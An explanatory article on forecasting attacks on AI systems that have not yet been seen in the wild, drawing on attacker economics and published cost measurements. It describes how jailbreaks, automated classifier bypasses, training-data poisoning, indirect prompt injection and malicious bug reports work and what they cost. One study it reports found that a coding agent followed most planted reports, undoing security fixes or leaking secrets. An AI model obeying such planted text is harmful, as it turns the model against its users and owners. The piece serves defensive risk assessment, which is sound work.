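# Estimating the likelihood of attacks on AI systems that have not yet been observed

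## What it means for an attack to be possible but unobserved

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave or leak information, or to copy it, against the wishes of its owner or users. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 research papers on such attacks from 2021 to July 2024. Criminals and states appear to have used only some of the attacks described in this research. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of the public web for planted instructions aimed at AI agents, which are programs that browse and act on a user's behalf. Google found many, mostly pranks and attempts to promote a business, but few that used the advanced data-stealing methods security researchers had published in 2025.

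People who defend AI systems have to decide how much to spend guarding against attacks missing from such findings. To do that, they need to estimate whether and when those attacks will come, with few or no past cases to count.

### The main kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. The alteration can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues cite the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors in 2022, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past face recognition at the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

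Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, or with what an agent remembers, to change its behaviour. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter so that their later malicious messages would get through.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file for an AI system to read and follow. A shop might hide a line on its website telling AI assistants to recommend it over its rivals. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text that the user wanted summarised can act as a command.

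A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In one example, a chatbot blocks a word written in plain English but answers when the user draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries and training a "student" model on them. Google notes that training a student this way also has legitimate uses. TechInformed reported a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of Google's model Gemini. Vassilev and colleagues define extraction more narrowly, as recovering a model's architecture or parameters. They cite findings that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive, but someone who only wants a student that performs well needs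 neither kind of copy.

### Threat models and attacks in the wild

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want to disrupt a service, force wrong outputs, extract private information or get round restrictions on use. The attacker's knowledge can range from the "white-box" case, where they know the training data and the model's design, to the "black-box" case, where they can do little more than send queries. They may control part of the training data, or only be able to change what is in front of the camera.

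Many published attacks work only under threat models that few real attackers fit. Researchers often choose the white-box case to test a system against the worst possible opponent. But Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop run by centres at Georgetown and Stanford, also criticised research that assumes an attacker can change individual pixels in the image a model receives. A fraudster in front of a phone camera usually cannot do that, but he can change his appearance, for example by wearing a wig.

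An attack is "in the wild" when a real attacker carries it out against a real target, outside research and authorised testing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) draws this line for ordinary software in order to keep a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, intending to succeed. Failed attempts and attacks on decoy machines count, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept (code that shows how an exploit would work) do not. CISA says that publishing a proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, but does not treat publication as a sign that exploitation has happened or will happen.

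The rule needs some adjustment for AI. An attacker who hides a sentence in a web page may run no malicious code. Intent is also harder to judge. Musser and colleagues point out that sunglasses can defeat face recognition, but people also wear them for ordinary reasons. Because failed attempts count, the number of attacks in the wild can be much larger than the number that succeed. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, but that figure doesn't show how many worked.

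### Three levels of evidence

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. In autumn 2025 it began to grade each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists the change under September, in data version 5.0.0, with three levels:

- feasible: the technique works in a research or academic setting
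- demonstrated: it works in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system
- realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident

Attacks on a single target can be at very different levels, as face recognition shows. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames with a computed pattern that makes a recognition system miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else. That evidence alone shows only that the technique is feasible, whereas the wigs in New Jersey are evidence of a realized attack. Cases such as the evasion of Proofpoint's email protection fall in between. Researchers trained a stand-in model, used it to work out what the real system would let through, and then beat the real system. Vassilev and colleagues say that this and similar demonstrations did not result in attacks in the wild.

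*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity to set priorities between emerging and mature threats. However, the maturity levels are a poor substitute for a probability. A technique becomes "realized" after one incident, even if nobody repeats it, while a technique that criminals use every week stays at "demonstrated" if nobody reports the attacks.

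### Why the record can be empty

Four quite different situations produce the same blank record.

An attack may be unobserved because nobody has tried it. Google's analysts write that threat actors weigh the effort and expense of an attack against what they stand to gain, and that indirect prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult. If this is why no attacks have been observed, the forecast depends on how that tradeoff changes. Attacks could begin abruptly once someone sells a cheap tool or AI agents gain access to bank accounts, and the earlier absence of attacks would have given little warning.

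Attackers may instead have tried and failed. Google notes that even compromised AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Here willing attackers already exist, so the forecast depends on how often they succeed. Better defences reduce that rate, but more capable agents may increase it, and an increase would lead to successful attacks almost at once. Defenders do get some warning in this case, because failed attempts can leave traces in their logs.

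Attacks may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. Musser and colleagues warn that detecting some attacks on AI takes machine-learning expertise that many security teams lack. If so, forecasting these attacks means predicting more of what is already happening. When detection improves, the number of known attacks will rise sharply even if attackers change nothing, and an analyst who takes that rise for an increase in attacks will be wrong about the trend.

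Finally, victims may have noticed an attack and not reported it. According to Musser and colleagues, organisations rarely share what they observe, and in 2023 they had no trusted forum for doing so. Ordinary software has the same problem. SecurityWeek found no public reports of exploitation for some of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, although CISA had confirmed that attackers exploited all of them. In such cases someone already has a record of the attack, so a confidential survey or a reporting law could bring it to light quickly. How many of these attacks become public depends more on disclosure rules than on what attackers do next.

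### A basic formula

More than one of these explanations can hold for the same attack, so it helps to give each its own number. The expected number of successful attacks in a period is

L = (able and willing attackers) × (attempts each) × (success rate)

An attack may be unobserved because nobody tries it, in which case one of the first two factors is zero, or because every attempt fails, in which case the success rate is zero. It may also succeed without being publicly recorded. A separate quantity accounts for this, the detection probability d, which is the chance that an attack that happened is noticed and enters a public record. If victims notice half of the successful attacks and 40% of those become public, d is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

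Take some invented figures. Fifty groups are able and willing to mount a certain attack, each tries ten times a year, and one attempt in a thousand works. Then L = 50 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.5. The chance that all 500 attempts fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, about 61%. The expression exp(−L) gives almost exactly the same figure whenever attempts are many and each is unlikely to work. So

chance of at least one successful attack = 1 − exp(−L) = 1 − exp(−0.5), about 39%

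chance of at least one recorded attack = 1 − exp(−L × d) = 1 − exp(−0.1), about 9.5%

An observer would most likely see no attacks that year, even though the chance of a successful one was more than one in three. The expected number of unrecorded attacks is L × (1 − d) = 0.4, so if these inputs are right, a year with an empty record still has a 33% chance of having contained at least one success.

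The public record depends on L and d only through their product, and very different worlds can share the same product:

| Expected successes (L) | Detection probability (d) | Chance of at least one attack | Chance of at least one recorded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 99% | 9.5% |

No amount of staring at the record will tell these three rows apart. That takes outside evidence about attackers, success rates or detection.

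The arithmetic also assumes that attempts succeed independently of one another and that recording one attack does not change the odds of recording the next. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another, so a single discovery can expose many targets at once. Attackers also share tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who found the same injection templates on multiple web domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Detections are also linked, because a security team that has found one case knows what to search for.

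Clustering can considerably change the chance of at least one attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone releases a reliable tool this year, that the tool would lead to five successful attacks on average, and that there would be none without it. L is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one attack is only about 10%, compared with the 39% that the formula gives, and any attacks will probably come several at a time.

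### What an estimate has to name

These estimates are meaningless until the event is defined. Attackers already use evasion, for example. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used the optimisation methods that are prominent in the research literature. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether they are estimating the likelihood of evasion in general, which is common, or of optimised evasion of that detector, which was still unobserved.

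Whether an attack counts as unobserved depends on the attacker as well as the method. In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* stated that the company had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" actors, a term for skilled and patient groups that often work for states. The same post described frequent model extraction by private-sector entities around the world, so a reader who asks only whether AI models are under attack could find support for either answer.

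A target needs a name and preferably a version, because developers who retrain a model often may close or open a hole from one month to the next. The period matters because L grows with it. At a constant rate, 0.5 expected successes a year gives a 22% chance of an attack within six months, 39% within one year and 92% within five years, so a probability is hard to interpret without its period.

An estimate also needs a threshold for harm. Google's search found a hidden line that changes an assistant's tone and commands that would delete every file on a user's machine, and both are indirect prompt injection. One estimate that a defender could use, and that later events could prove right or wrong, is the chance that during 2027 a criminal group plants instructions in an email, gets a company's deployed AI assistant to send out confidential files, and causes a loss of more than $1 million.

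## Economic theory: when an attack is worth the attacker's effort

The formula for expected attacks begins with the number of attackers who are able and willing. Research on the economics of computer crime mainly helps in judging willingness, and it usually assumes that the attacker wants money. According to *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), an attack is worthwhile for such an attacker only if the average gain across successful and failed attempts exceeds the cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into cash.

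### The attacker's choice

An attacker pays some costs once and others for every target. Developing the technique is a one-off cost, D. The marginal cost, c, is the cost of attacking one more target once the technique exists. There is also the expected punishment, F, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. If the attacker tries n targets, succeeds with a share p of them and keeps V dollars from each success, the attack makes money when

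n × p × V > D + (n × c) + F

Even then, the attacker may not bother, because criminals have limited time and staff and may have another way to reach the same goal with fewer resources.

Suppose a small criminal group can run one project a year and is choosing between two. One is an indirect prompt injection against AI shopping agents. It works on 90% of the agents it reaches, but the group must first find people who use the right agent, and each agent can spend only $150 without asking its owner. The other is an ordinary scam that emails people fake invoices, which one recipient in a thousand pays. All the figures are invented.

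| Option | Targets | Success rate | Kept per success | Marginal cost | Development | Expected punishment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 1,000 | 90% | $150 | $35 | $70,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Invoice scam | 100,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.30 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Injection, cheaper to develop | 1,000 | 90% | $150 | $35 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Injection, higher spending limit | 1,000 | 90% | $200 | $35 | $70,000 | $10,000 | $65,000 |
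| Invoice scam, better email filters | 100,000 | 0.06% | $1,000 | $0.30 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

The injection is 900 times as likely to work on any one target and would make money, but the group chooses the invoice scam because it is more profitable. The group would switch to the injection if the development cost dropped below $40,000, if the agents' spending limit rose above about $183, or if better email filters cut the scam's profit to $10,000. A forecaster who followed only the research on AI attacks would not predict a switch caused by better email filters, because the AI agents would be no different and no easier to attack.

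This reasoning assumes that the group has time for only one project, so choosing the better one means putting off the injection. If it could run both, it would add the injection immediately, because even the first version makes a profit.

### Why attackers leave most weaknesses alone

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) applies this reasoning to ordinary internet users. Florêncio and Herley ask why most people come to no harm although they reuse passwords, skip updates and ignore security warnings. They cite estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a year, which is hard to explain if attackers find and exploit everyone's weakest point.

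Their answer is that someone who attacks millions of people at once gets the average return and cannot pick out the easy victims in advance. For an attack on N users, the expected profit is

(1 − s) × Σ(pᵢ × Gᵢ) − C(N)

where pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, C(N) is the cost of attacking all N, and s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. A user with a terrible password can be safe simply because too few other people share the weakness to cover C(N).

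Florêncio and Herley consider an attack on people who use their dog's name as a bank password. They suppose that 1% of users do this, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred attackers do the same, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each earns, on average, one hundred-millionth of what a vulnerable account is worth per person attacked.

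Attackers may also ignore an attack when an easier one is equally valuable. Researchers found a way to make European payment terminals accept a card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves had little need for it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection.

Attackers often find it harder to make money from a system than to break into it. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank cannot reverse. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Attacks on AI systems can also earn little compared with the access they gain. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false news aimed at AI trading agents, estimates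 that posting an item costs almost nothing and that each extra victim adds no cost. Each agent that reads the item places about $16,000 in orders, but the attacker makes only about $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders. The attacker would make about $1,000 if 100 agents read the same feed, and about $100,000 if 10,000 did.

Attackers who must work separately on each target also face the problem of finding targets worth attacking. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, and the attacker needs one in 20 of the targets they attack to be worthwhile. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible feature about 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. His earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* says that targeted attacks need value that is both visible and concentrated in a few people. A company that advertises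 how much money its AI agents handle may meet both conditions.

Florêncio and Herley stress that the variety of people's bad habits protects them. This part of the argument applies poorly to AI agents, which vary much less because millions of people can use the same model with the same weakness. If an injection works on 90% of the copies of a popular agent, the attacker does not have to look for one user in a million. The agent's permissions and the quality of the bank's fraud checks then matter much more.

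### Small image changes and the cheapest route

The argument that attackers take the easiest route also casts doubt on a large body of research on evasion, which studies changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need such a change, and found no compelling case. It also reviewed examples that other researchers had used to justify the work, and found that the attacker had an easier option in each one.

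| Attacker's goal | Attack in the research | Easier route |
|---|---|---|
| Make self-driving cars miss a stop sign | A subtly altered sign | Knock the sign over or put a bag over it |
| Avoid traffic-camera fines | A subtly altered licence plate | A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs |
| Get past a guarded checkpoint as someone else | Glasses that fool face recognition | A prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard |
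| Cash a cheque for too much | A cheque that the machine misreads | Ordinary forgery, which may also fool a bank teller |

Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and already happens. When real attackers evade models, they often make large, obvious changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past copyright detectors, because their viewers will tolerate the altered picture. Attackers have made similarly obvious changes to phishing pages by cropping, masking or blurring them.

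Obvious changes can also take very little skill. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model for reading handwritten digits that had withstood many researchers' attempts to fool it with small changes. They drew a line at a random angle across each picture, which required no knowledge of how the model worked. They needed a median of six tries to make the model err.

But the easier route has to reach the same goal. A fallen sign affects only one junction, and anyone passing can see it and report it, so it would be useless to an attacker who wanted thousands of cars to fail at once. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, takes a partly different view in his own section, arguing that security depends on factors such as whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Reusing an error with those properties takes little extra effort, so a technique that isn't worthwhile against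 one target may be worthwhile against a million.

### The work-averse attacker

Attackers who already have a working technique have less reason to develop another. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, studied this for exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. They write the expected value of an exploit as n × r − c, where n is the number of systems it works on, r is the revenue from each and c is the cost. As users update their software, n falls. The attacker moves to a new exploit only when its revenue, minus the cost of developing it, exceeds what the old one still earns.

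Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this into a waiting time. Under simplifying assumptions, the best time to introduce a new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M ]

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, so C/r is the number of systems the attacker must compromise to earn it back. M is the number of extra systems that the new exploit makes vulnerable, λ is the rate at which users patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer when the exploit costs more to develop, and less time when it makes more extra systems vulnerable. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold cut in the bracketed quantity shortens the wait by the same amount, until the quantity reaches 1 and the attacker has no reason to wait.

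They tested the model on about two million records from Symantec's security software, looking at pairs of successive attacks on the same kinds of computer. Attackers mostly used one exploit per software version. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, disclosed 98 days apart, both of which attackers exploited. This exception fits the theory rather well, because the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no effort to make.

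This evidence is limited because the researchers could not observe attackers' revenue, and their fullest standard regression explained only 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Allodi and colleagues also mention other possible explanations, including a shortage of people who can write exploits. If a lucrative new target appeared, a work-averse attacker would develop an attack for it, but an attacker without the skill could not, so the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

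For AI, the model suggests that attackers will keep using plain methods, such as a hidden sentence on a web page, as long as those methods are profitable. Good defences against plain methods could then lead attackers to use advanced ones. This may happen faster than in the Symantec data. Allodi and Massacci found that the arrival of new exploits depends on how quickly users update, and an old exploit typically lasted about two years. The developer of a hosted AI model can update it for every user on the same day, so the income from an old technique may stop just as quickly.

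### Why use can jump

Most attackers do not develop their own techniques. Allodi and colleagues describe mass attackers as using a shared pool of exploits, some of which they rent on underground markets. Once someone publishes or sells a working tool, everyone else's development cost falls to the price of that tool.

Prompt injection is easy to copy in this way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the security organisation OWASP lists it as the top threat to language-model applications, partly because it is easy to reproduce. Developing new attacks is also getting cheaper. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated system for finding prompt injections. Training the system cost about $20 in model fees, not counting a subscription to the AI coding tool that ran the attacks.

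Use of an attack can rise smoothly or jump, depending on how its cost falls and how much attackers differ. Suppose 200 groups could run the injection attack from the earlier example. Their alternatives vary, so the development cost at which they would switch ranges evenly from $20,000 to $60,000. If the cost falls gradually from $70,000 to $60,000, no group switches, but five more switch with each further $1,000 drop. If instead someone releases a free tool while the cost is still $70,000, all 200 groups have a reason to switch at once.

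AI agents can also lower the marginal cost. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people has forced attackers to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable targets and generic attacks on thousands. Agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so even a low success rate would pay. The paper covers attacks on software in general, but an agent could also find out which companies use a vulnerable AI assistant and adapt an injection to each. If that cut the marginal cost in the example from $35 to $1, the injection would earn $54,000, more than the original scam. The group might also have time to run both. It would still have to get the money past the banks, and it is less clear that an agent could do that.

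Publication does not necessarily lead to more attacks overall. In a chapter of *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (Schneier, 2013), Ransbotham and Mitra studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When researchers disclosed a software flaw publicly at once, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more systems than when they first reported it privately, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Ransbotham and Mitra had predicted this, reasoning that public disclosure also makes defenders act faster. Popular attacks are also easy to notice, and attackers who go after the same victims have to share the proceeds. The number of attacks could therefore jump and then fall back.

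### Attackers the theory does not cover

Many attackers are not after money. Florêncio and Herley's model excludes those motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, along with the skilled and persistent groups that often work for states. Such attackers often don't need to turn their access into money, which is the hardest step for profit-seekers. Herley gives the example of the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Herley thinks they would have struggled to make money from this, but they did a lot of damage. Similarly, a vandal or activist who got a company's AI assistant to delete its files would not need a money mule.

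An analyst can keep the inequality by putting a dollar value on revenge, publicity or state secrets. Allodi and colleagues, for instance, allow revenue to include praise on hacker forums. But nobody can observe these values before an attack, and afterwards an analyst can always choose one that makes the attack look worthwhile. Allodi and Massacci similarly leave "dedicated" attackers out of their model because defenders cannot predict these attackers' motives and targets, and there is little data to test a model against.

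Attackers who do want money can also misjudge whether an attack will be profitable. In Florêncio and Herley's model, attackers learn what a victim is worth only by attacking, so someone has to lose money to discover that an attack is unprofitable. If 1,000 capable groups consider an unprofitable attack and 1% of them misjudge it, ten groups will try it, though they will probably give up afterwards. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether an attack will become routine than whether it will ever happen.

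That is a serious limitation if a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose 2,000 people can carry out some destructive attack on an AI system, one in 10,000 such people decides to try it in a given year whether or not they would profit, and half of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, which gives a 9.5% chance of at least one. If a shared tool raises the number of capable people to 200,000, the expected number is ten a year and at least one success is almost certain.

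### Asking what is possible instead of what is likely

Cryptographers mostly avoid estimating motives. They assume a capable attacker who knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they ask whether any attack is possible. Allodi and Massacci trace this worst-case thinking in computer security to Dolev and Yao (1983), and describe its attacker as able to do anything, read anything and exploit every vulnerability. In the work-averse model, that attacker is the special case in which a new exploit takes no effort to develop.

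The assumption works well in cryptography because defenders can often meet it. Strong encryption is cheap, and the same method protects everyone who uses it. AI developers have had nothing comparable. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, observed that attackers who adapt may get round any single published defence specific to AI, and concluded that developers need to combine several measures at different levels. This advice is sensible, but it does not establish which weakness a developer should fix first.

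Herley objects to worst-case security because it makes trade-offs impossible. If a defender must block every attack, blocking all but one is worth no more than blocking none. He accepts the approach for systems that need very high assurance, but points out that two billion internet users cannot each have a determined personal attacker. Estimates of likelihood have a different weakness, because attackers respond to what defenders do. A company that blocks only the most popular attack changes which attack takes the least effort.

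Dividing the yearly cost of a defence by the loss it would prevent gives the annual probability of attack at which the defence breaks even. This is a rough way to decide whether to estimate an attack's likelihood or ask only whether it is possible. A defence that costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $100 million is worth buying at any annual probability above 0.05%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that finely, so it makes sense to ask only whether the attack is possible. If the same defence would prevent a loss of $200,000, the break-even probability is 25% and an estimate of likelihood is useful.

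Worst-case thinking therefore suits decisions about what an AI system is allowed to do, such as whether an agent that reads strangers' emails can transfer large sums without a person's approval. Such restrictions are often easy to build in at the start but hard to add later. Worst-case thinking also suits models with so many users that one working attack could harm all of them. Estimates of likelihood are better for dividing limited resources, for example when a security team has forty known weaknesses and time to fix five.

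A defence that makes a system worse at its ordinary job is worth using only if attacks are common enough. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an image classifier that makes fewer mistakes than an undefended one on altered images but more on ordinary images. If it loses *a* points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains *b* points on altered ones, it is the better choice when altered images make up more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the total. For this classifier, the threshold was 7.1%. A system under constant attack might well exceed that threshold, but only if the attackers were making the kind of small change that the defence was designed to resist.

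## Experiments that measure the cost and skill an attack needs

Whether an attack is profitable depends on its cost, which researchers seldom publish in full. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave expenses in dollars, and none counted human effort. Papers on attacks usually measured what an attack requires by the number of queries, or inputs the attacker sends to the model.

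More recent experiments also report how much money and time an attack took. These figures can differ a thousandfold, partly because some researchers started with a working technique and others had to invent one. The figures also depend on what access the researchers had to the target and what they counted as a success.

### Expert hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, compared how long the institute's specialists took to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading models released six months apart. The jailbreak had to get answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

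On the first model, the specialist found and applied a weakness that was already public, but the second model required a new jailbreak, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer to develop. The gap between the two models is therefore probably much wider than 40-fold for a novice.

At an assumed $100 an hour, the specialist's time costs about $17 for the first model and $700 for the second, and many criminals could afford either. The stronger safeguards exclude more attackers by requiring skill than by raising the cost, because far more people can copy a public trick than can invent a new one. Nobody has measured how many people can invent one.

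Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break. Users of these models can train away refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

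More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much effort a company has put into defence, and cannot infer how hard an attack will be from the general trend in AI progress.

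A 2026 result suggests that strong safeguards have spread beyond biology. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. The earlier figure for biology was similar, at seven hours, though the models and requests were different. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the version the public used.

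### Automated jailbreaks

Even well-defended models can look cheap to attack when the attack is automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack on two of the strongest safeguards in use. The attack cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content. It cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries against the filter that checks inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. People had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful jailbreak.

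The institute ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says an ordinary account would probably lose access after repeatedly setting off the filters. The dollar figures also leave out labour. The institute spent months developing the technique, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. A criminal starting from nothing would need weeks or months of work before spending the $330.

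The attack was also only partly successful. The institute scored the answers by checking for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score on harmful questions rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. The average for GPT-5 was 75.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed defences against this attack.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research non-profit FAR.AI measured the cost of a less sophisticated approach in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program then combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. Candidates that passed two small tests were then tried on a full set of 72 harmful requests in each area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least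 75% of the requests in one area.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, the average for Grok was $24. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

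Some attackers need to pay only the lowest of these prices. Someone who wants help writing malicious software can use whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak, so safeguards that are expensive to defeat on one model may only send that person to another. Estimates for jailbreaks should start from the cheapest model to jailbreak that is good enough for the task. An attacker who wants to steal from a particular company has to deal with the AI system that the company uses, so estimates for prompt injection should start from the model in that system.

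Newer versions of a model are not always harder to attack. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for the newer model.

FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its software, and Timm and colleagues consider them more reliable for ranking models than for estimating absolute costs. The prices also exclude adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. The institute's $330 attack was adaptive. An attacker can choose the cheapest method that works, so the price of any single method may be far more than the attacker needs to pay.

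### Poisoned data and malicious bug reports

Much of the cost of a poisoning attack lies in getting tampered material into the training data. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and developers download whatever those addresses contain at the time. When a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy its domain name and put different pictures at the listed addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large datasets this way for $60.

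Researchers had commonly assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which the UK AI Security Institute announced in October 2025 as joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that poisoning may be easier than that. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

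Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the documents or a fixed number matters most for very large datasets. If the attacker needs 0.01% of the documents, they must plant 1,000 in a dataset of 10 million and 1 million in a dataset of 10 billion. If 250 are enough in both cases, the larger dataset's size gives no extra protection.

However, a useful attack would take more than writing 250 documents. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, but an attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering. An attacker would also earn nothing from making a model produce gibberish, and might need more documents to teach it something profitable, such as recommending a fraudulent investment, and to make that behaviour persist through later training.

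Malicious bug reports cost far less. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested an AI agent that reads a bug report and changes the program to fix the bug. They used an open-weight model to write 51 misleading reports. Some were complaints that an earlier security fix had broken something, with a request to undo it. Others were meant to make the agent add code that would leak secrets, or to waste its time.

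The agent wrote a change in response to each of the 51 reports, and 46 of the changes did what the attacker wanted. Each report cost the attacker about $0.0003 in model fees. Running the agent cost the defender an average of $0.87 per report, almost 3,000 times as much. The best filter for incoming reports cost about $0.003 per report and caught 24 of the 51 reports.

Przymus and colleagues worked on copies of five popular software projects, so the changes did not need a maintainer's approval. An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance, but judged that closer human review could stop most of them. The price also excludes both the work of building the system that generated the reports and the accounts an attacker would need to submit them.

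Even so, the price of writing the reports hardly limits the attack. If only one report in 10,000 put a flaw into released software, the reports would cost about $3 per success. Posting 10,000 reports without maintainers noticing would be much harder than paying for them. Cheaper text would therefore barely increase the likelihood of attack, but letting repair agents publish changes without human review could increase it a great deal.

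### The cost of inventing and the cost of repeating

Most of the low prices are for repeating an attack that researchers had already developed.

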